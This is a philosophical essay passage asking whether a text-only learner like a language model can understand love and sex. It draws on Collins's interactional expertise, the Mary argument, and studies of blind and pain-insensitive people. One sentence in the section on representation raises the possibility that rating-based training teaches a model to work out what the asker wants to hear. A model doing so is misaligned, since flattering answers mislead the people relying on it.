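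Love also raises a problem about whom to defer to. No profession can settle whether Daniel loves Ruth in the way a botanist can settle whether a tree is a beech. The closest thing to an expert is anyone who has been in love, which is most people. The supposed experts on sex disagree, as the surveys about oral-genital contact showed. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could leave some of its words without a definite reference. They add that the same is probably true of people on a smaller scale.

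I think the larger weakness is that deference is so undemanding.

 

Mandelkern and Linzen call reference "surprisingly easy" and claim only that a model's words may refer. A learner that relied only on deference to other speakers could use the word "love" to refer to love while knowing no more about love than Luke knows about Peano.

### "Language contains practice"

Harry Collins claims that language can teach much more. He began studying gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and eventually learned to talk about their work well enough to pass for one of them under questioning, though he had never done any of it. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) calls this interactional expertise, the ability to converse expertly about a skill without being able to practise it. People acquire it by talking with those who can practise the skill. He places it between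 formal knowledge, which people can state, and practical skill.

Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, gives three meanings to his slogan that "language contains practice". The first is that a community's practices shape its talk. There would be no tennis talk if nobody played tennis, but once it exists, anyone who becomes fluent in it can understand the game. The second is that this understanding lets people make practical judgements as sound as a player's, though it doesn't teach them to play, just as nobody learns to ride a bike by talking about it. The third is that people pick up much of this understanding without anyone stating it, from how practitioners use words and from what they leave unsaid.

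Collins's best argument comes from the division of labour. Each specialist on a large physics project can do only one or two of the jobs, but they all have to understand one another's work to cooperate. They cannot have learned this by doing one another's jobs, so they must have learned it largely from talk. An outsider who is fluent but can do none of the jobs has only one or two fewer skills than each specialist.

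Something similar must be true of love and sex, since nobody has more than a small share of the experiences these words cover. Someone who married happily at twenty and has never been left can still understand a friend's divorce by listening to the friend. But like the physicists, the listener has some practice to start from.

Immersion in language can teach someone about a practice only if its practitioners talk about it. Collins gives the example of soldiers, who seem reluctant to describe the front line to people who were not there, while much public talk of war is jingoistic and misleading. Similarly, people mostly have sex in private, many of them say little about it, and a lot of what they publish about it is boastful or meant to arouse the reader.

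Collins finds it implausible that fluency would let someone imagine giving birth, suffering torture or "the ecstasy of sexual desire and love", though he allows that writers sometimes seem to produce such experiences in readers. He counts someone as understanding a practice if they can pass for a practitioner, which sidesteps the question of whether a person without these experiences can really understand them. Anyone who thinks the concept of desire includes some knowledge of how it feels will find this definition too generous.

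### Madeleine

The physicists, the coaches and Collins himself are all human. The dispute over whether language could do as much for a computer came to center on a woman called Madeleine, whom Oliver Sacks described in a 1985 book. According to Collins, she had been blind and in a wheelchair from birth and could not perform simple tasks for herself, but long conversations with her carers had made her fully fluent. Doug Lenat used her case against Dreyfus, arguing that if she could become fluent without a typical working body, so could a computer.

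Dreyfus thought a creature's concepts depend on what its body lets it do. He argued that even a talking lion would not share our concept of a chair, because its legs are wrong for sitting in one. Collins sided with Lenat and answered that Dreyfus had confused the individual with the community. English speakers have the concept of a chair because most of them sit, and a lion cub that could talk and grew up among people would learn from them what chairs are. By the same reasoning, the speakers of a language can have much to say about love only if some of them fall in love, but not all of them have to.

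The weak point in Lenat's argument is that Madeleine did have a body. The philosopher Evan Selinger pressed this point in *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), a four-part exchange. He challenged Collins to show how something with no body could become fluent in any language. Collins accepted that he had shown less than he thought about the irrelevance of the body, but said that the body Selinger's argument required was still "a vestigial thing". He was more interested in how the ability to learn from talk shrinks as the body does. Dreyfus thought both had a point but still held that full understanding requires bodily engagement.

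Madeleine, wrote two later critics, Ribeiro and Lima, "had enough of a body to feel loved, hated, sad or happy", and other people fed, washed and carried her. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, accept this for the sake of argument. They reply that Madeleine also understood things about other people's lives that she could not have experienced, and ask where she could have got this understanding except from conversation. That is a fair defence of Collins's theory as it applies to people, but it does not help Lenat, because nobody has cared for a computer in the way that people cared for Madeleine.

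In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins calls his earlier support for Lenat "over-hasty". He changed his mind after thinking about imaginary aliens, but he says cats and dogs illustrate the same point. Many grow up in human families, surrounded by talk, and none has learned to speak. So immersion is not enough without the right kind of brain, and human brains evolved together with human bodies.

He now distinguishes three senses of "body". The *individual body* is a particular person's body, with its abilities and limitations. The *species body* is the typical human body, which shaped both human language and the kind of brain that can learn it. The *generalised body* is what humans share with other animals. It includes several sense organs, a sense of up and down, of movement and of gravity, and "a sense of bonding with others".

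Madeleine's individual body was severely limited, but she had the species body's brain and a generalised body. A computer without robotic parts has neither. Collins leaves open whether it needs them. He thinks that if engineers could build a machine that mimicked a human brain, it could potentially learn any human culture from talk alone. He says people who think a generalised body is necessary have yet to show that it is, or to say how much of one would be enough. They might also deny that sensors for gravity and movement count as senses.

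This open question is more pressing for love than for physics because of the sense of bonding. A person could reasonably doubt that anyone needs that sense to understand gravitational waves, and still think a learner needs it to understand why Marta put her foot on Joel's.

### Growing up on the internet

Language models have since become fluent without a generalised body, which partly answers Selinger's challenge. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) describes his approach as in one way a "friend" of recent AI, because both give language a large role. But he argues that learning from the internet is not the same as being brought up.

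Children learn to speak, and begin to learn right from wrong, among a few people who treat them consistently and whom they can trust. They learn to read later, at school. A model starts roughly at that later stage, without the years in a family. Collins imagines a newborn who can read and has the whole internet instead of a family. He thinks she would form no stable picture of the world even though she was conscious, so making a model conscious would not solve the problem.

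Collins is mainly trying to explain why chatbots make things up and have no moral compass. He mentions love only to note that people usually describe the absence of normal early care as a lack of love. But his argument applies to love at least as well as to truth, because most people first learn about love when somebody looks after them, years before they can read about it. He suggests that future models might get an equivalent of this upbringing if they could understand speech and recognise objects well enough. A follow-up, *More problems of large language models*, sorts the models' failures into 13 kinds and again traces them to one main cause, the sources of their information.

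Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, are more specific about what those sources leave out. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper from the fringe of their field. The physicists could tell it should be ignored, for reasons that were almost all tacit and that they had learned largely by talking with colleagues. Models learn mainly from what people write down, and scientists write down only part of this knowledge, often later. Collins and Thorne expect that models could soon learn from speech as well, but they think the speech would have to come in a structured order, as it does for a child. They decline to say whether models understand anything.

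A couple is about as small and closed as a group can be. Marta and Joel worked out between themselves what "tired" means and how far Joel can take the airport story, and neither has any reason to write it down. Other couples do write about such things, in novels, letters and posts asking strangers for advice. A text-only model can learn from these that couples have private meanings and what those meanings tend to be like. To learn Marta and Joel's private meanings, it would need a record of their conversations, probably over months.

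## The view that such a learner gets only part of each concept

On this view, a text-only learner gets much of the concepts of love and sex, but not all of either. With a long enough record of Marta and Joel's conversations, it could work out what "tired" means between them and still not know what it is like to want someone. Proponents disagree about what the missing part is, and critics doubt that it belongs to the concept at all.

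### Mary, and a reader called Nora

Chalmers compared his pure thinker to Mary, a scientist in Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Confined to a black-and-white room, Mary learns every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. She knows which wavelengths reach the eye and how the brain then makes the lungs and vocal cords produce the sentence "The sky is blue". Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something when she is let out and first sees red.

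Jackson was arguing against physicalism, the view that all facts are physical facts. He reasoned that if Mary had all the physical facts and still learned something, then some facts are not physical. He later gave up this argument, and his *Postscript on Qualia* holds that someone could in principle deduce the redness of red from enough information about the physical world. But a person can reject his original conclusion about physicalism and still think that Mary lacked something in her room, and the comparison with language models depends only on that second claim.

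Jackson thought the same argument worked for bodily sensations, and his list of what physical information leaves out includes "pangs of jealousy". *In Defense of type-A Materialism* (De Sá Pereira, 2016) retells the story with sex in place of colour. In this version, Mary is a neuroscientist who knows everything about the physiology of the female orgasm but has never had one. She traces the problem to low testosterone, treats it, asks a co-worker on a date and finds out what an orgasm feels like.

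A language model is worse off than either Mary, because each of them has all the physical facts and the model has only what people chose to write down. Jackson's Mary has also seen black, white and grey, and de Sá Pereira's has a body and has had sex. A closer comparison is an imaginary woman, Nora, who has read everything anyone ever wrote about love and desire but has never felt attracted or attached to anybody. If she has never been hungry or in pain either, she starts to resemble a language model, though she also becomes hard to imagine as a person.

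### An ability, or a new way of thinking

In *What Experience Teaches*, Lewis (1988) holds that knowing what an experience is like is having an ability to remember, imagine and recognise it. On his view, Mary learns no new fact when she leaves the room. She gains an ability, like someone who has read about bicycles and finally rides one. Most commentators take Lewis to mean that no knowledge of facts is involved at all. In *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, Schwarz considers this a misreading.

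This fits the case of sex well. After her first orgasm, the neuroscientist can remember it and recognise the next one. Nora can do neither, and when she reads a sex scene she cannot imagine the feelings it describes.

It suits love less well. Nora cannot remember being in love, but people who have been in love are not very good at recognising it. Some realise they loved someone only after leaving them, and their friends often notice first. Friends judge by conduct, such as whose calls a person always answers, and Nora could do that too. So if Lewis is right, she is missing less of the concept of love than of the concept of sex.

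*Imagining, recognizing and discriminating* defends a revised version, in which knowing what an experience is like means being able to distinguish having or imagining it from having or imagining any other experience. A person could probably pass this test for orgasm, but the test looks too strict for love, because many people who have been in love could not reliably tell it from infatuation at the time.

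*Knowing What It Is Like* (2024) examines a conflict between two plausible claims, using falling in love as one of its examples. One claim is that people know what an experience is like only if they have had it. The other is that they know this only if they know an answer to the question "What is it like?" Nora knows thousands of answers. Asked what it is like when someone leaves you, she might say that the flat seems too big and that you keep composing messages you don't send. People who had been through it would agree with her. She seems to meet the second requirement, but she fails the first.

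Other physicalists reply to Jackson that Mary gets a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. Someone can know that Mark Twain was a writer without knowing that Samuel Clemens was, although the same fact makes both true. Similarly, Mary knew about experiences of red under a scientific description, and now she can think about them through having had one. Philosophers call the concept she supposedly gains a phenomenal concept. Some think it depends on the ability to recognise the experience, while others think it contains a sample of it, rather as a quotation contains the words it quotes.

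If they are right, then in the case of sex, Nora fairly clearly lacks the concept of arousal that other people get from experience. She has only their other concept of it, which comes from science or conversation.

It is hard to say what the sample would be for love. Joel misses Marta when she travels, is content beside her on a Sunday and is sometimes furious with her, but none of these feelings is the feeling of love. He might have a phenomenal concept of each, and his concept of love might draw on them all without itself being a phenomenal concept. Nora would then lack several parts of the concept but still have those that concern promises, conduct and other people's expectations.

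This view fits what *Thought and experience*, a research project at Umeå University, calls limited concept empiricism. On this position, people can acquire concepts of simple sensory qualities, such as red and pain, only through experience. Even critics of Locke often accept this, but according to the project's description, philosophers have asserted it more often than they have carefully defended it. Sexual arousal is plausibly one of these qualities, but love is not simple enough to be one.

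### Whether she had the concept all along

Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, rejects even the limited position. He argues against the claim that, except in odd cases such as brain surgery or miracles, a human being can have certain concepts of experience only after having the experience.

His argument depends on separating a concept from a conception, meaning the beliefs that go with it. Tyler Burge imagined a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. When the doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, the patient accepts that he was wrong, instead of saying he meant something else by the word. So he was thinking about arthritis all along, but with a poor conception of it.

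Ball thinks Mary is in the same position. Once outside, she can truly say "I used to wonder what it's like to see red, but now I know." This makes sense only if she now knows the same thing she used to wonder about, so she must already have had the concept while she was wondering. He also points out that if she gained a new concept, she would learn an enormous number of things at once, including things that would hardly surprise her, such as that what it is like to see red is not a number.

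He extends the argument to a Mary who has never felt pain, and it also applies to Nora. She can think "I will never know what it is like to be in love", and she needs the concept of love to think it. The philosopher Michael Tye reached the same conclusion about Mary. According to de Sá Pereira, Tye thinks that what Mary gains is acquaintance, the way you know a city you have visited. Tye counts the feeling of jealousy among the things he is acquainted with.

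De Sá Pereira objects with another version of his story. This time the neuroscientist's first orgasm comes spontaneously, without sex, and she wonders whether it is an orgasm or a side effect of the testosterone. She already has the textbook concept, but her question makes sense only if she also has a second one, which she has just formed from the feeling and has not yet connected with the first.

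He seems to be right about orgasm. But people ask the corresponding question, "Is this love?", even when they have been in love before. They already have a concept formed from the feeling, so they can't just be trying to match a new sensation to a word from books. They want to know whether the feeling is part of something larger, for example whether it will last and what they would give up for it, and Nora could help them with that.

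Ball accepts that Mary's conception of red is "impoverished" while she is in the room, because she has no images or memories of red. On his argument, Nora would likewise have the concept of desire but a poor conception of it.

### Having a concept and mastering it

Alter, in *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, thinks the phenomenal-concept reply survives with a small change, even if Mary can get the concept from other people. He distinguishes having a concept from mastering it. Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis, but his doctor has mastered it. Perhaps nobody can master the concept of red without having seen red. On a milder version, mastery would require only the ability to recognise the experience when it comes, which someone might be able to do the first time.

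Ball replies in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery* by comparing mastery of a concept to mastery of the piano. One pianist plays with great feeling but cannot manage the hardest pieces, another has superb technique but sounds wooden, and a third improvises brilliantly but cannot read music. Saying only that a pianist has not mastered the instrument leaves out which of these skills the pianist has. Mastery of a concept also has several parts, which can include knowing facts, being able to judge unusual cases, being able to imagine, having links to a community and having had certain experiences. Ball adds that someone who has only heard of elms hasn't fully mastered the concept of an elm either, so red is less special than Alter's argument requires.

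This is a good criticism of Alter, but supporters of the partial view can also use it to make their view more precise. They should say which skills the learner is missing.

One skill involved in understanding sex is judging which acts count as sex, and Nora might do this better than the students in the surveys, since she has read all the surveys. She would also know what most couples regard as a betrayal. But she could not notice arousal in herself, or imagine how a touch would feel to someone who wanted it.

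In the case of love, she could explain why Marta laughed at the airport story and predict that Joel would cancel his week, but she could not call up the feeling of being missed. Plenty of people, by contrast, have loved someone for forty years and still give bad advice about love.

### What it takes to share a concept

Deference requires a thinker. Nora is a person, so nobody doubts that she has thoughts about love, but a language model might represent only the word "love", not love itself.

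According to one theory of representation, associated with Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, what a state represents depends on its function. A state represents a rash if its function is to carry information about rashes so that the whole system can serve its purpose. A pure text predictor's purpose is to predict words, and it can get "John succeeded Richard I" right by tracking which sentences are common, without representing either king. By this reasoning, GPT-3 had no concept of love, however well it used the word.

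A chatbot that sorts patients by urgency is different, even if it also receives only text. If it is wrong about a patient's rash, it gives the wrong advice, so part of it has the function of tracking rashes. A chatbot that advises couples would similarly have to track whether they love each other.

The learner would need more than that to share the human concept. It would have to be able to recombine its thoughts. If it can think that Joel misses Marta and that Daniel forgives Ruth, it should also be able to think that Joel forgives Marta. Its use of the word would also have to follow other people's, for instance by changing when someone corrects it. Current chatbots at least write as if they meet both conditions.

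This argument requires a sharper contrast between predictors and chatbots than actually exists. A model that kept track of Daniel's love could more easily predict his refusal to part with Ruth's coats, so representing more than words may be useful even in a text predictor. Developers also now train text predictors further to give answers that people rate highly. This training may give part of the model the function of tracking whether a couple are in love, or only that of working out what the person asking would like to hear.

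Even if the chatbot shares the concept, this mainly means that it thinks about the same thing as people do. Burge's patient knew little medicine but had felt aches and pains, whereas the chatbot has excellent textbook knowledge and has never felt anything similar. The usual examples of deference therefore show that a thinker can have a concept without expert knowledge, but they are much weaker evidence that it can have one without any experience.

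### How people come by abstract words

Some psychologists have reached a version of the partial view by studying how people store and learn words. The neuroscientist Yanchao Bi proposed in 2021 that the human brain codes knowledge in two ways, through the senses and through language. A sighted person may know that strawberries are red both from seeing them and from hearing people say so. Much of the evidence comes from brain studies of people born blind. If Bi is right, a text-only model might have something like the language-based code but not the sensory one.

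If abstract words depended on language alone, the division would matter most for words like "strawberry". The psychologist Anna Borghi thinks people learn abstract words largely through other people, because these words refer to nothing one can point at. A child who asks whether she loves her hamster needs somebody to talk it over with. This favours the text-only learner up to a point, since much of what people say about love also appears in writing. But the child talks with someone who knows her and has seen her with the hamster, while a model in training mostly reads what people said to somebody else.

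Love is also a poor example of a purely verbal concept. Kousta, Vigliocco and colleagues found that abstract words tend to rely on emotion more than concrete words do, so it would be partly wrong to expect the body to matter for "hammer" and only language to matter for "love". The finding concerns how people process words, and it doesn't establish that a different kind of learner needs emotion to understand them. But it is a reason not to assume that "love" is easy for a text-only model because it is abstract.

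In *Grounding Intelligence*, Abbate and Gaudenzi build on Barsalou's theory but still count much of what current AI does as intelligence, which they call "ungrounded". They think such systems have no motives of their own, so the systems would presumably lack both the feelings of love and what Frankfurt thought love mainly consists of.

### What an inexperienced judge cannot weigh

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot evaluate some experiences in advance. Her best-known example is having a first child. Friends can tell you they are glad they had a child, but in her view you cannot work out from this what it will be like for you or how much you will value it, because having a child may also change what you care about.

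First love is plausibly similar. Nora can report that most people who have been in love would not give up the memory, but she can't judge what being in love would be worth to her. When a friend asks whether to move abroad for someone, she can weigh the salary and the friend's past, but she has to rely on other people's word for how much being in love should count. A person who has never been in love has the same trouble, and so, on Paul's argument, does anyone facing a new experience. The gap is therefore between experienced and inexperienced judges rather than between people and machines.

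With sex, the difficulty is probably greatest before the first time. Someone who has had sex can reasonably guess whether they would enjoy it with someone new, but Nora has only surveys to base a guess on.

### Whether the missing part belongs to the concept

De Sá Pereira would say that Nora lacks an experience but her concept is complete. He argues that nobody needs to be a dogfish to understand fully what it is like to be one. When his neuroscientist has her first orgasm, she gains a new representation of it, but he thinks this representation is not conceptual and adds nothing to what she understands. The example of the doctor who has never had a migraine seems to support his view, since no patient would say the doctor doesn't know what a migraine is.

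Whether he is right depends on what people do with the experience afterwards. If a concept is what someone uses to sort cases and draw inferences, it is reasonable to count remembered feeling as part of the concept when it regularly leads people to judgements they could not otherwise reach. Suppose a friend says that her new boyfriend is kind, remembers birthdays and always asks about her day, but that she comes home from seeing him feeling slightly lonely. Someone who once felt that way beside a kind man may see at once that the friend doesn't love him. If Nora reaches the same judgements from her reading, however, de Sá Pereira has the better case.

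The partial view therefore predicts that a text-only model will come close to people in most inferences and judgements about love and sex. It should be able to identify what counts as cheating, explain why an apology failed and predict who is likely to forgive whom. It should do worse where the answer depends on how something would feel, especially if few people have written about that feeling. A person can answer such a question by imagining the situation, even if nobody has described it. The gap between the model and people should be wider for sex than for love and, within love, wider for longing than for commitment.

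Only some of those who think Mary lacked something can expect this result. If she lacked abilities, as Lewis thought, the lack should show up in tasks that people solve by imagining or remembering. But in 1982 Jackson defended the possibility that the felt qualities of experience have no effect on the physical world. In that case they would not affect what people write, and a text-only model's answers could not reveal that it had missed them.

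## What people understand of experiences they have never had

Nora is imaginary, but many real people lack an experience that people around them talk about. Some have been blind since birth, a few have never felt physical pain, and some adults have never been sexually attracted to anyone. Researchers can question them and compare their answers with other people's. Finding that they misunderstand what they have missed would support Locke and be strong evidence that a text-only model can't learn what love and sex are. If they understand it well, we need to know what they learned from besides words.

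### Colour without sight

Locke thought a blind person might learn to say that marigolds are yellow and still suppose that yellow was a texture. But Kelli, a blind child whom Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied for *Language and Experience* (1985), knew at four that colour belongs to physical things and that only eyes can detect it. She also knew that her dog was golden, grass was green and milk was white.

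She did fit some visual words to her own body. When someone told her to look up, she raised her hands, because she explored things by touch. For her, "look" seems to have meant something like "explore", using whatever sense you have for it. The word referred to something in her own life, which it could not do for a learner with no way of exploring anything.

Blind adults know how colours relate to one another. They judge orange and red to be similar, and both to be unlike blue and green. *Colour Envisioned* (Saysani, Corballis and Corballis, 2018) mapped such judgements and found that blind people's map of the colours broadly resembled sighted people's. Blind adults also know that staring is intense and prolonged while peeking is brief, and they distinguish a flash from a glow.

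In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) looked for the limits of such knowledge. They tested 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and compared some of the answers with those of 35 more sighted people online. In the main task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They worked out how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. A correlation of 1 would mean that both groups sorted in the same pattern.

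They also scored how easily sighted people could put each kind of pile into words. The score is higher when people use fewer different words and agree on them.

| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people put it into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind participants did worst on colour. Sighted participants sorted the animals into consistent piles of white, pink, grey and brown, but blind participants did not. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which sighted people described in a word or two.

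Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. If they know that an animal is a bird, for example, they can infer that it has feathers. Their mistakes support this explanation. Half the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of the sighted participants picked the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and legs. Among the blind participants, 63% picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

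The same reasoning sometimes led blind participants to more accurate answers than sighted participants gave. Fifty-five percent of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants said that sharks have skin. Sharks do have scales, but the scales are too fine to see easily.

Reasoning from an animal's kind doesn't help much with its colour. Polar bears, swans and sheep are all white and have little else in common. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued in a published reply, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, that the way sighted people talk is little help in learning animals' typical colours. People may not mention what everyone can see, though Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence that people talk about animals' colours less than their shapes. Writing about love could have similar gaps. Someone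 describing a long marriage may never mention the other person's weight in the bed, because anyone who shares a bed knows about it.

Locke thought a blind person could learn the shape of a statue from a description but not its colour, because the blind person has felt shapes. Kim and colleagues say their data cannot fully rule out this alternative explanation. If Locke is right, the blind participants did well on shape because they had a related experience to build on, and we should not expect the same success from a system with no senses at all.

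Judy Kim and other colleagues later tested whether blind people understand why things have the colours they do. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that the study compared 19 sighted people with 20 born blind. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they gave similar reasons. Both groups also reasoned in the same way about invented objects that nobody had seen.

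Blind people seem to understand colour better than they remember the facts about it, which is close to the opposite of what Locke expected. A text-only model has read far more than any blind person has heard, so it may well know more of the facts too.

I expect one more difference to matter for love. In an earlier study that Kim and colleagues describe, blind and sighted people largely agreed on which everyday objects were similar, but the blind participants took colour into account less often, even when they knew, for example, that bananas are yellow. Nora might likewise know that people hate eating alone after a separation but forget it when she advises a friend.

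### Where the brain keeps this knowledge

Two people who give the same answers may still store what they know in different ways. In *Neural Representation of Visual Concepts in People Born Blind*, Striem-Amit, Wang, Bi and Caramazza (2018) scanned people's brains while they heard words for things a blind person can partly sense, such as "rain", things a blind person cannot sense at all, such as "rainbow" and "red", and things nobody can see or touch, such as "freedom".

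In the people born blind, part of the left anterior temporal lobe, at the side of the brain towards the front, responded more to "rainbow" and "freedom" than to "rain". To that extent, a blind person's concept of a rainbow resembles everybody's concept of freedom. But neighbouring areas distinguished the two, and the brains of the blind participants, who had never perceived a rainbow, still treated it as an object.

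*Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (Wang, Men and colleagues, 2020) compared how blind and sighted people store knowledge of the colours of things. It found that the same part of the left anterior temporal lobe stored this knowledge in both groups, while some other regions did so only in sighted people. This fits Bi's proposal that the brain stores knowledge in a language-based code as well as a sensory one.

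These results suggest that a concept of colour doesn't have to be a re-run of seeing colours, since blind people who have never seen colours still have a working concept of them. They don't establish that the language-based code would work alone, because people in both groups also have plenty of other sensory knowledge. A blind person who thinks about a rainbow, for example, knows what rain feels like.

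### Passing for someone who has had the experience

Harry Collins and Robert Evans have a more demanding test than sorting cards. In their imitation game, a judge who belongs to some group types questions to two hidden people and tries to work out which of them also belongs. The real member answers naturally, while the other person pretends to be one. Judges make up their own questions and usually ask six to eight.

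In the best-known version, colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision, and judges could not tell them from people who did. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes Collins's explanation that the colour-blind players had spent their whole lives immersed in the language of people who see colours. When people with normal colour vision pretended to be colour-blind, the judges caught them. Few of these players had spent much time listening to colour-blind people talk about colour.

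Perfect pitch is the ability to name a musical note without hearing another note for comparison. By one estimate, about one person in 10,000 has it. People without perfect pitch could not pass as having it, but people who cannot tell red from green could pass as having normal color vision. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) attributes this difference to how well each group knew the language of the people they were imitating. Colorblind people hear others talk about red and green every day, but most people never hear anyone talk about what perfect pitch is like.

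If this explanation is right, never having had an experience limits people's understanding of it less than not being around others who talk about it. That is encouraging for a model trained on text, since people write about love all the time. But people keep parts of sex to themselves, and on those a model may be in the same position as someone without perfect pitch who is pretending to have it.

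Rodrigo Ribeiro, who had worked on these experiments with Collins, later objected that they measure the judges as much as the pretenders. Colour-blind judges know that other people wrongly think colour-blind people read traffic lights by the position of the lamp, so they can catch impostors by asking about traffic lights. Judges with normal colour vision may not know what to ask, because they have never had to think about what seeing colour involves. Collins and Evans accept that the judge matters, but reply that a colour-blind pretender still has to give convincing answers. I think Ribeiro's point is more damaging than they allow. If the questions were easy, passing was not much of an achievement. People in love are probably no better at thinking up hard questions about love.

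In 2007 Collins and Evans tried a harder case, people who had been blind from very early in life, to find the point at which language was no longer enough. Blind people did better at passing as sighted than sighted people did at passing as blind. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), Collins and Evans admit that they did not really believe their own hypothesis and were "genuinely surprised" not to find its limit.

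Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, point out weaknesses in this experiment. Some judges may have asked harder questions than others. Some people also took more than one role, so they could use what they had learned as players when judging, and the analysis ignored this. Arsal and colleagues therefore gave everybody the same task, which was to imagine crossing a busy street at traffic lights and say aloud what they were thinking.

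Eight blind and eight sighted people did this twice, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Seven of the blind speakers had been blind from birth and one from the age of three, though all could perceive at least some light. One blind speaker, describing a real crossing, described waving a hand forward to warn turning cars. Pretending to be sighted, the same person talked about making eye contact with the driver so that the driver would know who was going first.

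The researchers then gave the transcripts to 46 blind judges, 136 sighted university judges who had little contact with blind people, and 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around. The judges decided whether each speaker was genuine or pretending. The scores below are sums of coefficients from the researchers' statistical model. A score of zero is chance level, and a judge with no bias toward either answer who scored 0.94 would be right about 68% of the time.

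| Judges | Telling blind people from sighted pretenders | Telling sighted people from blind pretenders |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Sighted specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Other sighted judges | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Blind judges were best at catching sighted impostors, as Collins and Evans would expect. The sighted specialists, who had learned by working with blind people, came next. Arsal and colleagues take their results as evidence that people can acquire such tacit knowledge by immersion in the group that has it.

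The last column supports Collins and Evans less well. They had predicted that sighted judges would only be guessing when they tried to spot blind pretenders, but a score of 0.67 corresponds to being right about 63% of the time. A lifetime among sighted people had therefore not made the blind speakers perfect imitators.

The study used only eight speakers from each group, however, and judges had other clues to who was pretending. The blind speakers were on average 20 years older than the sighted ones, which may have affected how they talked. Their genuine accounts also averaged 338 words, against 184 for the sighted pretenders. Some judges may have noticed only that the real accounts were longer, but length is itself a sign of experience, because crossing a street by ear takes a lot of thought and someone who has never done it leaves most of that thought out. Similar omissions might expose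 a person inventing a first heartbreak.

### Games about sexuality

Collins and his colleagues have also run games about social groups, including some about sexuality. Reisz (2011), in *Imitation of life*, reports that in early trials at Cardiff University, straight students were much better at passing as gay than non-churchgoing students were at passing as Christian. Reisz treats this as a sign of how far attitudes had changed since Alan Turing was convicted of indecency.

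The imitation game in which straight and gay students pose as each other is the one closest to the subject of desire, but it gives little evidence about whether anyone can understand desire without having felt it. A straight student asked about a first crush on another man can remember his first crush on a woman and change the details. Gay students have also had plenty of practice at hearing straight people talk about attraction. A comparison with someone who has never felt attraction to anybody would be more interesting.

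Men and women have to understand each other in much the same way. Collins and Evans argue that ordinary social life depends on this, since men and women coordinate their lives through conversation even though neither can have all of the other's experiences. This understanding has limits, because in a more careful version of the game they found that judges of both sexes could pick out impostors more often than by chance.

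Collins and Evans say that their hypothesis is hard to test. They have to show that anyone who fails had every opportunity to learn the language, and that anyone who passes learned only from language, and they say that both conditions are rare. No blind person has learned about sight only from language, because blind people also live with sighted people, touch the same furniture and notice when someone else finds the keys first.

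### Other people's pain

Pain is closer to love and desire than colour is, because it is a feeling that moves people to act and that other people care about. A very small number of people are born unable to feel it. They break bones and burn themselves without noticing, but they grow up among people who wince, cry out and tell them to be careful.

In *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) asked 12 people born unable to feel pain to judge how much pain others were in, and compared their judgments with those of people who feel pain normally. The two groups gave similar ratings to verbal descriptions of painful situations and were about equally likely to see pain in photographs and films of faces.

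The third task used video clips of people having accidents, with no visible faces or audible cries. The people who had never felt pain rated the pain in the clips lower than the comparison group did, and their ratings varied more. They also found the clips less unpleasant to watch. Those of them who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy gave higher ratings of pain, a pattern not found in the comparison group.

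This fits the partial view well. A verbal description or an unhappy face already contains much of the answer, and the patients could use it as well as anyone. They did worse when they saw only the injury and had to judge how it would feel. Twelve people is a small sample, though it is hard to find many more with such a rare condition.

It also suggests that other emotional experiences, such as fear and sadness, can make up for never having felt pain. The patients who responded more strongly to other people's emotions in general were better at recognising pain. A model could match the patients' answers to the verbal questions without having any similar experience to help it with the other tasks.

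The same comparison would be worth making with love. Suppose that in a story, Joel leaves a party early and sits in the car while Marta stays and talks to somebody she used to live with. If the writer adds that he felt sick, almost anyone can identify jealousy. If the writer adds only that he turned the radio on and off again, a reader who has been in Joel's position may see more in it than one who has not.

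### Before the first romance

The abstract of Collins's 2004 paper ends with a line from "Too Young", a song that Nat King Cole made famous. In the song, adults tell a young couple that they have only heard the word "love" and cannot yet understand it.

Children have a fair idea of romance before they have any of their own. In *Conceptions of Cross-Sex Friendships and Romantic Relationships in Early Adolescence*, Connolly, Craig and colleagues (1999) asked more than 1,700 pupils aged about 9 to 14 to describe romantic relationships and friendships with the other sex. The pupils clearly distinguished the two, associating romance with passion and commitment, and friendship more with doing things together. Many of the younger pupils would have had little or no romantic experience.

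This shows that they could tell the two kinds of relationship apart and say what usually goes with each, but not that they would give good advice to someone whose girlfriend had stopped answering messages. Teenagers who have only watched romance often seem surprised by how much of it is spent waiting, even though they knew its usual features.

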